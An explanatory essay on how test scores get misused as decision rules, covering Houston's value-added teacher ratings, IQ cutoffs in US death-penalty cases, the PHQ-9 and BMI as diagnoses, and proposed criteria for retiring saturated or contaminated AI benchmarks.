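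According to The Hechinger Report, the national average balances about six states where evaluation worked very well against another six where performance fell. Some states would end up at each extreme by chance, so these results are weak guidance on which systems to copy. Bleiberg and colleagues also scored each state's system on ten features that experts recommend, and found little evidence that systems with more of these features did better.

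### Houston and the retreat

Houston used its ratings more aggressively than most districts. For several years, pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district made a low value-added score a reason not to renew a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of ineffective teachers, whom its board defined as those with a value-added index of −2 or lower. The share of these teachers who left rose from 20.3% in the 2011–12 school year, before the new policy, to 25% in 2013–14.

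The local union and several teachers sued in 2014. Their lawsuit was one of more than a dozen like it around the country, according to Education Week (2017). The teachers argued that they could not challenge a score when nobody would show them how SAS had calculated it. SAS withheld its software as a trade secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. To correct a mistake in one teacher's data, the district would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which could change everyone else's score. Rothstein, now an expert witness for the teachers, could not reproduce the scores even with far more access than a teacher had.

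In May 2017 the judge, Stephen Smith, compared the teachers' position to that of two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed the urine samples, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court had overturned the dismissals. Smith ruled that the teachers' claim about unfair procedure could go forward, but he did not issue a final verdict against the district.

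The ruling concerned whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly. Smith treated their value as a measure of effective teaching as a separate question, on which the district won. The teachers had argued that the scores were too biased and unstable to be a rational basis for decisions, but Smith held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". Rothstein had conceded under questioning that there was fairly good evidence that the scores correlate with teachers' effects on test results. The constitutional standard in Houston was much less demanding than the one in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, where the workers had relied on a civil rights statute under which the employer had to show that its test related to the job.

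The parties settled that October. The district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees (*Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*, American School & University, 2017). It had ended its contract with SAS the year before. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement would in practice end dismissals based on value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

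Congress had removed the federal pressure before the ruling. The Every Student Succeeds Act of December 2015 replaced No Child Left Behind and barred the federal education department from making states evaluate teachers by test scores. States could now drop the practice, but many districts kept it. In 2019, 75% of the large districts in a national database still gave some weight to student achievement in teacher evaluations, and 61% used evaluations as a criterion for dismissal.

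The 2015 law still requires states to test reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade and once in high school, and states still publish the results as evidence of what pupils know. The American Statistical Association also considered value-added models legitimate for comparing teacher training programmes, where averaging over many teachers makes the results more stable. Bleiberg and colleagues used state test scores to show that the evaluation reforms had not raised achievement.

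## IQ scores used to decide who may be executed

A federal judge in Houston accepted that a school district could judge teachers with a blunt measure, but the US Supreme Court has asked states to take more care when they use IQ scores in death penalty cases. In 2002 it ruled that the Constitution forbids states to execute people with an intellectual disability, and courts now rely heavily on IQ tests to decide who has one. Good Morning America reported a Death Penalty Information Center estimate that as many as 20% of the roughly 2,100 people on death row may have some degree of intellectual disability.

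### A rank within an age group

In 1905 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a test to identify schoolchildren who needed extra help, and IQ tests still serve this purpose. The publisher of a modern test first gives it to a large sample of people of different ages, whose results, called norms, become the standard for later test takers. The publisher sets the average for each age group at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. A score of 70 is therefore two standard deviations below average, and only about 2% of people the same age score lower. An IQ score is a rank among people of the same age rather than an amount of intelligence.

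Clinicians diagnose intellectual disability when a person's intellectual functioning is well below average, they have serious difficulty with adaptive functioning (everyday skills such as communication, self-care or work), and both problems began in childhood. An IQ score is evidence for the first criterion. The diagnosis helps determine a person's schooling, benefits and treatment, and a clinician who is unsure about a score can weigh it against everything else known about the person.

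### How 70 became a legal line

Daryl Atkins abducted, robbed and shot dead an airman, Eric Nesbitt. One psychologist testified that Atkins had an IQ of 59, and another that he was of at least average intelligence. The jury sentenced him to death. At the time, juries could weigh a defendant's disability case by case. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court instead banned the execution of anyone with an intellectual disability. It reasoned that such people are less able to control impulses, learn from experience and foresee consequences, so they are less to blame for their crimes and harder to deter. They are also more likely to make false confessions.

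The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that the Court mentioned clinical definitions that put the upper limit for intellectual disability at an IQ of about 70, but left states to decide how to identify the people the ban protects. Some states turned "about 70" into a fixed limit. Alabama's highest court required an IQ of 70 or below. Florida's law set the limit at two standard deviations below the mean, which legislative staff had noted could extend to 75. But in 2007 the Florida Supreme Court held that a defendant who scored above 70 could not present any other evidence of disability.

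The states had added a step to the interpretation/use argument by inferring a person's blameworthiness from their IQ score. Psychologists had long used IQ scores in diagnosis, but the figure of 70 came from a convention about standard deviations, not from research on how responsible people are for their crimes.

### Measurement error near the line

A person who takes an IQ test twice rarely gets the same score, because health, lucky guesses and the examiner's manner all affect the result. Psychologists define a person's true score as the average they would get over many independent attempts. The typical distance between one score and the true score is the standard error of measurement (SEM):

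SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of scores in the population, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. The latest Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the WAIS-5, has a reliability of 0.97, so its SEM is 15 × √0.03, or about 2.6 points. That is very precise for a psychological test, but a score of 72 still has a 95% interval from about 67 to 77. If the error is equally likely in either direction, there is about a 22% chance that the true score is below 70.

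Florida's rule did not account for the margin of error in IQ scores. Freddie Lee Hall, who had murdered a pregnant woman in 1978, took nine IQ tests over 40 years and scored between 60 and 80. The sentencing court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, which left scores from 71 to 80, and Florida's courts rejected his claim of intellectual disability. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four, reasoning that "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number." Courts must now let a defendant whose score is within the test's margin of error present other evidence, such as school records and testimony about everyday skills. The majority took the margin to be about five points, so the ruling covers scores up to 75.

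Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, objected that five points is not the right margin for every test. The SEM of Hall's most recent test was 2.16, so five points was more than two SEMs. Alito also pointed out that states may require defendants to prove that they more likely than not have a disability. A score of 74 on a test with an SEM of 2 leaves only about a 2.5% chance that the true score is 70 or below. But a score of 74 isn't enough to win the case, which weakens this objection. The ruling only lets the defendant present more evidence, and Hall still had to prove his disability.

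Three years later, in *Moore v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court restricted how judges may interpret the margin of error. A Texas court had considered two IQ scores, 74 and 78, from a man sentenced to death for a killing during a robbery. The lower score had a range of 69 to 79. The Texas court reasoned that he had probably been depressed during the test and had a motive to do badly, so his real IQ must be in the upper part of the range. The Supreme Court held that such reasons cannot narrow a test's margin of error. It also faulted the Texas court for departing from clinical standards by stressing what the man could do, including how well he behaved in prison, over what he couldn't. The Texas court again found that he was not intellectually disabled, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that he was.

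### Norms that go out of date

Measurement error can raise or lower a score, but old norms usually raise it. During the twentieth century, each generation answered more IQ questions correctly than the one before. This rise, called the Flynn effect, has been about 3 points a decade in the United States. At that rate, someone two standard deviations below today's average would score about 76 instead of 70 on a test with norms from 20 years ago, which is outside the five-point margin in *Hall*.

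Pietschnig and Voracek's *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015) combined 271 samples covering almost four million people in 31 countries. It estimated that full-scale scores rose by 0.28 points a year, though the gains had slowed in recent decades. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* used school records to examine the effect on individual children. Their scores fell substantially when schools first retested them on a newer edition of the test, but rose very slightly when schools reused the same edition.

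The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) recommends subtracting 0.3 points from an IQ score for every year since the publisher collected the test's norms. The main objection is that an average gain for a whole population may not apply to a particular person. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, cite a study of more than 10,000 American teenagers in which scores rose by 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs over 130 but fell by 4.9 points a decade among those under 70. If this held for defendants near the legal cutoff, the correction would move their scores in the wrong direction. But the study used only one type of puzzle. When 49 adults with low IQs took both the third and fourth editions of the WAIS, the results implied a Flynn effect of 2.8 points a decade, close to the 3 points that the AAIDD's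 correction assumes.

The effect may also have weakened. Winter and colleagues compared the scores of 186 people who took both the fourth and fifth editions of the WAIS, some starting with the old test and some with the new. The group averaged 101.6 on the old test and 99.7 on the new one. The two sets of norms are about 16 years apart, so the difference amounts to 1.2 points a decade. A second study, of 98 teenagers, found the same rate. Both samples are small, and the new edition calculates IQ from seven subtests instead of ten, which makes the two scales harder to link and may account for part of the apparent slowdown.

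Winter and colleagues describe a prisoner, under the pseudonym Jerome D., for whom the choice of correction determined whether he met his state's IQ requirement, a corrected score of 75 or below. In 2024 he scored 80 on the fourth edition, whose norms were then 16.5 years old. The standard correction took off five points, which brought him to 75. A correction of 1.2 points a decade would have taken off two, leaving him at 78, which was too high. He had also scored 78 on the same edition in 2009, when its norms were new, and the small correction had left him at 77.5. Over 15 years, his uncorrected score therefore rose by two points while his corrected score fell by 2.5.

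Publishers update ageing norms by testing a new sample and releasing a new edition, now usually every 10 to 15 years. They used to take longer, and left the 1949 Wechsler test for children unrevised for 25 years. According to Winter and colleagues, clinicians who knew about the Flynn effect pressed for faster revisions, and the cases that followed *Atkins* added to the pressure. Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, publishers are responsible for updating norms often enough to keep scores accurate. The American Psychological Association's ethics code prohibits psychologists from basing decisions on obsolete tests or on results that are out of date for the purpose, but neither document sets a fixed expiry date.

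Those rules work best for a psychologist who is choosing a test today. A court may need to know what a 50-year-old prisoner was like at 12, because the disability must have begun in childhood, and no new test can show that. A school-age score also usually dates from before the crime, when the child could not have been scoring low to avoid a death sentence. An old score isn't necessarily inflated, because inflation depends on how old the norms were on the day of the test. Jerome D. first took an IQ test in 1991, when its norms were two years old, so that score needs a correction of only 0.6 points.

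Giving a prisoner a new test can also produce a misleading score, because practice raises scores and a prisoner facing execution has a reason to do badly. People younger than 70 who took the WAIS-5 twice, about a month apart, scored an average of 3.7 points higher the second time. Another prisoner described by Winter and colleagues took seven IQ tests, scoring 72 at age ten, 87 at twelve and 73 at 32. They attribute the higher scores in between to practice, but could not rule out that he had deliberately done badly on the last test.

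### Five scores above 70

The U.S. Supreme Court did not explain in *Hall* or *Moore* how to combine several IQ scores, and the question arose again in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Clifton Smith, who committed a murder in Alabama in 1997, had scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. On his most recent test, the 95% interval ran from 70 to 79 and the 90% interval from 71 to 78, so whether the interval included 70 depended on which confidence level a court used. A federal district judge called it a close case, considered Smith's difficulties in everyday life, and found him intellectually disabled.

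An appeals court upheld the finding in 2023, partly because the range around Smith's lowest score went down to 69. Alito called this reasoning "flagrantly unsound", and the statistics support him. If a person with a true score of 78 takes five tests, each with an SEM of 2.6 and independent errors, there is about a 48% chance that at least one score will be 75 or lower, within five points of 70. A rule based on the lowest score therefore becomes more lenient with every extra test. The appeals court later rejected such a rule and said it had considered all the scores along with expert testimony.

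Alito proposed three ways to combine scores, which were a statistical composite, the median (74 for Smith), or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. The composite is the most rigorous, but its margin of error depends on what counts as error. If each pair of Smith's tests correlates 0.92, as the fourth and fifth editions of the WAIS do, his composite is about 73.7. This is slightly below his average of 74.6 because few people score this low on all five tests. If only the error within each test counts, and each test has a reliability of 0.97, the 95% interval is 71.4 to 76.1, and Alito would let a court reject the claim. If disagreement between tests also counts, the interval is 69.9 to 77.6, and Smith could continue. Either way, the uncorrected scores alone make an IQ of 70 or below unlikely, so his claim depended on the other evidence.

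On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without ruling on the question, which left the decision in Smith's favour in place. The Court did not announce the vote, but The New Republic inferred from the separate opinions that it was five to four. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the dismissal, noted that none of the three experts at Smith's hearing had used any of the methods Alabama now proposed. They had all looked at the scores alongside other evidence and used their clinical judgement. Sotomayor also saw little sign that lower courts were confused, since Smith's lawyers had found only 43 cases in 12 years in which courts weighed several scores. Justice Clarence Thomas wanted to overrule *Atkins*.

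### A fixed line or clinical judgement

The best argument for a fixed IQ cutoff is that it makes decisions predictable and treats defendants equally. Alito warned that without one, these cases become battles between experts. The lower courts in Smith's case had acknowledged that the outcome largely depended on which expert the judge believed. Alito also found evidence about adaptive functioning too subjective, and thought details such as whether Smith had a bank account had little to do with how much he was to blame for a murder. Clinicians developed their definitions partly to decide who should receive services, which is a different question from who deserves the death penalty.

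Clinicians reply that a strict cut-off doesn't treat equal people equally. If two people both have a true score of exactly 70 and each takes one test, they will fall on opposite sides of the line about half the time. Combining several tests reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The American Psychological Association and the AAIDD also argue that an IQ score is not enough on its own, because someone who scores above 70 may have such severe difficulties in daily life that they function like someone with a lower score. In *Hall*, neither Florida nor its supporters could name a medical professional who favoured the strict cut-off. Alito's point about purpose also applies to the fixed line, since the figure of 70 comes from clinical practice too.

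John Blume, a Cornell law professor who tracks death penalty cases, told Texas Public Radio (2014) that results differed starkly between states with a fixed IQ cut-off and states that allowed for measurement error. A narrower definition of intellectual disability could also affect people who have committed no crime. Disability Scoop's *Supreme Court Punts On Deciding How Intellectual Disability Is Defined* (2026) quotes a concern that officials could have used such a definition to restrict who qualifies for services.

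Clinical judgement doesn't always prevail either. A month after dismissing Smith's case, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by Victor Saldaño, a prisoner in Texas. Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*, reports that experts for both the defence and the state had found him ineligible for execution, but that Texas was now likely to execute him.

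## A depression questionnaire and body mass index used as diagnoses

Clinicians told the Supreme Court that an IQ score isn't enough on its own for a diagnosis. Yet doctors and health officials have often used two simpler measures more or less as diagnoses. The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire about symptoms of depression, and body mass index (BMI) compares a person's weight with their height. Both work well for some purposes, and their critics have mostly proposed restricting their use rather than abandoning them.

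### Nine questions and a cut-off

On the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ), patients report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine symptoms, such as low mood or trouble concentrating. The symptoms come from the American diagnostic criteria for major depression. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27.

Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, reported results for 6,000 patients at 15 clinics. Mental health professionals who hadn't seen the answers interviewed 580 of them by telephone within two days, and diagnosed 41 with major depression. Of those 41, 36 had scored 10 or more on the questionnaire, a sensitivity of 88%. Its specificity, the share of people without major depression who scored below 10, was also 88%. The scores had the kind of pattern that Cronbach and Meehl looked for, correlating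 most strongly with a scale of general mental health (0.73) and most weakly with one of bodily pain (0.33).

The developers thought the questionnaire could help diagnose depression as well as measure its severity, but they expected a clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania before making a final diagnosis. They chose 5, 10, 15 and 20 as the boundaries between levels of severity partly because these numbers are easy to remember.

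Of the 580 patients in their study, 103 scored 10 or more. Thirty-six of these had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. Treating a score of 10 or more as a diagnosis of major depression, without further checks, would have given a prevalence of 17.8%, compared with 7.1% based on the interviews.

### Why most positive results can be wrong

Forty-one cases are too few to measure sensitivity precisely. Levis, Benedetti and Thombs (2019), in *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression*, pooled the individual records of 17,357 people from 58 studies. They gave priority to 29 studies whose interviewers could ask follow-up questions and use clinical judgement. Against those interviews, a cut-off of 10 had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85%, the best combined result of any cut-off. Against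 most fully scripted interviews, which people without clinical training can read out, the sensitivity was 70%. The questionnaire's accuracy therefore depends partly on which interview researchers use as the criterion.

Suppose 1,000 patients fill in the questionnaire and 12% of them have major depression. With a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85%, the results are:

| | Score of 10 or more | Score below 10 | Total |
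|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 106 | 14 | 120 |
| No major depression | 132 | 748 | 880 |
| Total | 238 | 762 | 1,000 |

About 24% of the patients screen positive, and only 44% of those (106 out of 238) have depression. The test misclassifies a similar share of patients with and without depression, but the group without it is more than seven times as large, so false positives outnumber true positives.

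That can still be a good result for a screen. Clinicians would find 106 of the 120 cases by interviewing 238 patients instead of 1,000. A patient who scores below 10 has only about a 2% chance of having major depression. The false positives take up time and cause some worry, but the interview corrects them. They do more harm when a doctor skips the interview and prescribes treatment based on the score alone.

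Even an accurate screen may not improve anyone's health. When Levis and colleagues published their analysis in 2019, American guidelines recommended screening for depression in primary care, but Canadian and British guidelines advised against routine screening, citing a lack of good trials showing a benefit, the cost, and the risk of overdiagnosis. In Kane's terms, the pooled analysis supports inferring a probable diagnosis from a score, but the decision to screen everyone needs evidence from trials.

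### Counting cases with a screen

Interviewing thousands of people is expensive, so researchers often report the share who score 10 or more as the prevalence of depression. With the same sensitivity and specificity, and a true prevalence of p, that share is:

0.88p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.73p

Even in a population where nobody has major depression, 15% would screen positive. The overestimate is therefore worst where depression is rare:

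| True prevalence | Share scoring 10 or more | Overestimate | Positives who have major depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.5% | 8.2 times | 11% |
| 5% | 18.7% | 3.7 times | 24% |
| 12% | 23.8% | 2.0 times | 44% |
| 30% | 36.9% | 1.2 times | 72% |

The questionnaire also understates differences in depression rates between populations. If 12% of one group and 2% of another have depression, it is six times as common in the first group, but the share who screen positive would be only about 1.4 times as high.

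Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, combined 44 studies in which 9,242 people had completed both the questionnaire and a clinical interview. The prevalence of depression was 24.6% by questionnaire and 12.1% by interview. On average, the questionnaire figure was 3.8 times the interview figure in studies where prevalence by interview was below 10%, and 1.3 times where it was at least 20%. The researchers compared using the questionnaire to estimate prevalence to reporting the share of women with a positive mammogram as the prevalence of breast cancer.

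Raising the cut-off can make the prevalence estimate accurate in one population but not in others. At a cut-off of 14, the 2019 analysis gives a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 95%. With a true prevalence of 12%, 12.1% of people would then screen positive, but only because the number of false positives happens to nearly match the number of missed cases. More than a third of the people with depression would still be missed, so a cut-off that estimates prevalence well can be a poor screen. If the true prevalence were 5%, the estimate would be 8%, and if it were 30%, the estimate would be 23%.

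Levis and colleagues found that a cut-off of 14 was best on average, with a pooled difference from the interviews of only half a percentage point. But in more than half of the individual studies, the estimate was at least a quarter too high or too low. They calculated that a new study's estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 percentage points too low to 15 too high, and they found no characteristic of the studies or patients that would let a researcher correct the error.

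### An official figure of 13.1%

American health officials still report prevalence this way. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025), from the National Center for Health Statistics, put the prevalence of depression at 13.1% among Americans aged 12 and over. Its notes define depression as a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9, which they describe as a "validated screening instrument". CNN's McPhillips and Christensen reported in *As depression becomes more common in the US, treatment rates vary* that more than one in eight people "have been depressed in recent years".

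The questionnaire's developers had supported its use in surveys. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2008) examined an eight-question version in a telephone survey of 198,678 Americans. It found that 8.6% scored 10 or more, and that these people had many more days on which poor health limited their lives. This is evidence that a high score identifies people who are struggling. But the study compared the cut-off with another way of scoring the same answers, not with an interview, so it couldn't show how many high scorers had a depressive disorder.

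We also can't assume that the official figure is double the true one. If the specificity were 85% in the general population, at least 15% of Americans would score 10 or more. The survey found only 13.1%, so the specificity must be higher than 85% outside the clinic. One likely reason is that most of the pooled studies took place in healthcare settings, where physical illness can cause tiredness and poor sleep in people who aren't depressed.

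Nobody knows how much higher the specificity is, and small differences change the prevalence estimate considerably. In *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025) used earlier data from the same national survey, in which 788 of 8,301 adults (9.5%) scored 10 or more. With a sensitivity of 85%, that result implies a true prevalence of about 2% if the specificity is 92%, but nearly 7% if it is 96%. Köse and colleagues therefore treated both sensitivity and specificity as uncertain. Even with a favourable cut-off and a starting assumption that the prevalence was probably below 10%, they could only narrow it to between 1.3% and 8.2%.

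The questionnaire may be more useful for tracking changes over time. Brody and Hughes report that the share scoring 10 or more rose from 8.2% in 2013–2014 to 13.1% in 2021–2023. If the error rates stayed the same, depression became more common, and by more than those 4.9 points, because only part of any true increase shows up in the scores. However, in 2021 the survey began having participants answer the depression questions on a computer. People may admit more to a computer than to an interviewer, which would account for some of the rise.

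Questionnaires sometimes give a lower figure than interviews. A German national survey, *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*, used a stricter scoring rule that requires several frequent symptoms. It put the rate of depression at 2.7%, compared with 3.9% from a scripted interview. The totals were fairly close, but only 54.5% of the people the questionnaire counted as depressed also met the interview's criteria. That might be accurate enough for a health ministry to plan its budget, but it isn't accurate enough for a doctor to decide whom to treat.

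Researchers can get a better estimate by using the questionnaire only to screen patients. They give it to everyone, interview all those who score 10 or more, and then interview a random sample of the rest. In the example of 1,000 patients, they would interview the 238 who screened positive and perhaps 100 of the 762 who screened negative. They would expect to find about two cases among those 100, which implies about 14 among all 762. Adding the 106 cases from the first group gives the correct total of 120, and only about a third of the patients need to be interviewed. The estimate would be rough with so few interviews of patients who screened negative, but interviewing more of them would make it more precise.

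### From populations to patients

BMI began as a statistic about populations. In the 1830s the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who wanted to describe the average man, found that adults' weight rises roughly with the square of their height. Dividing weight in kilograms by the square of height in metres therefore gives a number that depends little on height. Someone 1.75 metres tall who weighs 92 kilograms has a BMI of 92/1.75², or about 30.

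In 1972 the American physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues compared several such formulas in more than 7,000 men from five countries. Quetelet's was the least related to height and tracked the thickness of fat under the skin at least as well as the others. Keys named it the body mass index and recommended it for studying groups, where errors about individuals partly cancel out.

Doctors then adopted BMI for individuals. By the late 1990s, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) both classed adults with a BMI of 25 or more as overweight and 30 or more as obese. BMI also became a way to ration treatment. In 1991, an NIH panel reserved weight-loss surgery for people with a BMI of at least 40, or at least 35 if they had a serious related illness. A patient can be dangerously ill from an eating disorder without being thin. Yet American insurers have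 used BMI to decide whether to pay for hospital treatment of eating disorders, which can lead to substandard care, according to an American Medical Association report quoted by Patient Care Online (2023).

### Whom BMI misclassifies

BMI can't distinguish fat from muscle or show where the fat is, and fat around the abdominal organs is more dangerous than fat on the hips. *Accuracy of body mass index in diagnosing obesity in the adult general population* (Romero-Corral and colleagues, 2008) compared BMI with estimates of body fat in 13,601 Americans. A BMI of 30 or more had a specificity of 95% in men and 99% in women, so it seldom labelled a lean person obese. But its sensitivity was only 36% in men and 49% in women. BMI therefore misses people of ordinary weight with too much fat more often than it mislabels muscular athletes as obese. These figures depend on the researchers' thresholds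 for excess fat, which were 25% of body weight for men and 35% for women. Higher thresholds would make BMI look more sensitive.

The same BMI also carries different risks in different populations. In *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk in England*, a study of 1.47 million adults, Caleyachetty and colleagues (2021) found that South Asian people with a BMI of 23.9 had the same risk of type 2 diabetes as white people with a BMI of 30. A doctor who waited until a South Asian patient's BMI reached 30 before checking for diabetes would often check too late.

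Measuring BMI takes only scales and a measuring stick, and two nurses will get nearly the same answer. An error of one centimetre in the height of the person in the example would change their BMI by about a third of a point. Waist measurements vary more, depending on where and how tightly someone holds the tape. BMI also predicts deaths in large populations. The Prospective Studies Collaboration (2009) pooled data on about 900,000 adults and found the lowest death rates at BMIs between 22.5 and 25, with each five points above that range associated with about 30% higher mortality. This is strong evidence for using BMI to compare populations or to decide who needs further assessment, but it doesn't show that a particular person with a BMI of 31 is ill.

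### Narrowing the use of BMI

In June 2023 the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' group, adopted a policy that kept BMI but reduced its role. The AMA called BMI an imperfect measure of body fat because it doesn't account for differences between ethnic groups, sexes and ages, and said doctors should use it alongside other measures, such as waist circumference. The policy also opposes using BMI as the only reason to deny payment for treatment (NY1, *AMA decries BMI as a sole predictor of health*, 2023), but the AMA can't make insurers comply.

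Abolishing BMI would have removed a measure that some patients still need. Contemporary Pediatrics (2023) gives the example of an underweight patient whose low BMI prompts a doctor to check for malnutrition. The AMA notes that there are no good reference data on children's waist size, so BMI adjusted for age remains the best available standard for them. Keeping BMI for narrower uses also preserves decades of records that researchers need to follow trends. The disadvantage is that BMI stays in every patient's file, where it is easy to misuse.

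A commission of the journal *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* went further in January 2025 and redefined obesity. It recommended using BMI only to study populations and to screen patients. Under its definition, a doctor diagnosing obesity must confirm excess fat, either by measuring it directly or by finding that both the patient's BMI and their waist circumference, waist-to-hip ratio or waist-to-height ratio are too high. If two of those three waist measurements are too high, the patient's BMI can be normal. The doctor may assume excess fat in anyone with a BMI above 40.

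The doctor then checks whether excess fat is already impairing the person's organs or daily activities. If it is, the person has "clinical obesity", which the commission considers an illness in its own right. If not, the person has "preclinical obesity", which mainly calls for monitoring and advice, and sometimes for treatment to reduce risk. A muscular person with a BMI of 30 and a slim waist would have neither. Someone with a BMI of 27, a large waist and heart failure caused by excess fat would have clinical obesity.

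The new rules restrict the use of BMI but classify more people as obese. Fourman and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of a New Obesity Definition Among the All of Us Cohort*, applied them to about 301,000 American volunteers. The share with obesity rose from 42.9% to 68.6%, because many people with a BMI below 30 had large waists. About 36% had clinical obesity. The volunteers don't represent the whole country, but the results show that an insurer's choice of category greatly affects how many people it covers. Covering only clinical obesity could leave some people untreated until they suffered harm that treatment might have prevented. The new cut-offs for waist size and organ damage also need evidence that the people they select benefit from treatment.

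About 75 medical organisations endorsed the new definition when it appeared, but the WHO's guideline on weight-loss drugs, published in December 2025, still defined obesity in adults as a BMI of 30 or more.

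## Criteria for retiring or replacing a benchmark

Doctors have narrowed the use of BMI, and the publishers of IQ tests regularly release new editions. Few AI benchmarks have anyone responsible for limiting their use or updating them, so people often keep using them after they stop being informative. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce abusive text, no longer distinguished between several versions of GPT. Researchers still used it widely after 2024, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026).

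### Rules from educational testing

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* allow a test to stay in use while it is useful, but its developer and publisher must watch for new research and for changes in the subject or the recommended conditions of use. If any of these weakens the interpretation of the scores, the developer and publisher must amend, revise or withdraw the test. They should call a test "revised" only if they have changed it significantly, and they must warn users when scores from two versions are not strictly comparable.

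The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003) quotes a rule from the 1999 edition of the Standards that the people who try out new questions should be as representative as possible of those who will take the test. Developers of AI benchmarks can't follow this rule because the models that will take the benchmark next year don't exist yet. They can only check the benchmark again as new models appear.

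### Proposals for AI benchmarks

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) lists seven reasons to stop using a benchmark for current and future models. Four concern the test itself: saturation, contamination, a high rate of errors, and unbalanced answers. For example, if nearly every case in a fault-detection test is harmless, a model can score well by calling everything harmless. The other three concern changes around the test: the task may stop mattering, its simplifying assumptions may stop holding, or its terms may change meaning.

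The proposed criteria deliberately set no thresholds and are compared to case law, in which precedents accumulate. Under the proposal, a benchmark's developers, or an outside body such as a government agency, would publish a report stating which version to stop using, why, from what date, what to use instead and how to interpret old results. Developers could appeal, and a decision to retire a benchmark could cover only part of it.

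Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer a number for one of the seven reasons. Their saturation index compares the best score on a benchmark with the fifth best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

index = e^(−R²)

Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is 1 if the two models being compared tie, 0.37 if they are one standard error apart and 0.02 if they are two apart. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the paper calls high saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% scored that high. Keeping test items private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a smaller standard error.

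The standard error also depends on a debatable choice. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root to stop very large tests from dominating the results, so SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks count as 27. In September 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 81.2%, 80% and 79.2% on that benchmark for three of its models. Comparing the highest score with the lowest gives an index of 0.97 using the square root and 0.40 using all 731 tasks.

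When the researchers checked their index by counting every item, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of its five saturation bands. The order of the benchmarks changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore good for choosing which benchmarks to examine, but poor as an automatic trigger for retiring one.

### Six criteria

The criteria in the table combine these proposals with the older cases from education and medicine. The numerical thresholds are new, and so is using the last two criteria or an audit measure to decide whether to retire an AI benchmark.

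| Criterion | Measurable sign | Basis | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items set the ceiling | The best score is within five points of the share of sound items | San Joaquin and colleagues, on saturation and errors; threshold new | SWE-bench Verified, with a best score of 80.9% and a rough ceiling of 83.6% |
| Items are exposed | Models recite answers, or do clearly worse on fresh items of the same kind | San Joaquin and colleagues, on contamination | SWE-bench Verified, where three companies' models reproduced original fixes or problem texts |
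| Gains are missing from an audit measure | The audit measure shows less than half the gain, and chance can't explain the difference | New for AI; adapted from Koretz's studies of schools | Kentucky, where mathematics gains on the federal test were a quarter of those on the state test |
| Scores no longer separate systems | Differences among the top five systems are within chance | Akhtar and colleagues | RealToxicityPrompts |
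| The present use has no evidence of its own | Nobody can name a study supporting the step from score to decision | New; adapted from the *Standards* and Kane | State achievement tests used to rate teachers |
| A flaw in the measure causes harm | Correcting the flaw would prevent the harm | New; adapted from Messick | A BMI cut-off of 30 that delays diabetes checks for South Asian patients |

Each criterion applies to a particular use of a benchmark. For example, a rule-in test that every new model passes can't rank those models, but passing it can still justify safeguards.

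Which criterion a benchmark meets also affects how to fix it. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024. Faulty questions explain this plateau better than random noise, which the newsletter suggests could account for the differences between scores. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of a 90% score is only a quarter of a point, too small for luck with the choice of questions to explain a five-point range. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a review that found errors in 6.5% of MMLU's questions, which puts the ceiling at roughly 93.5%. Correcting those questions might help, but adding more of the same quality would not.

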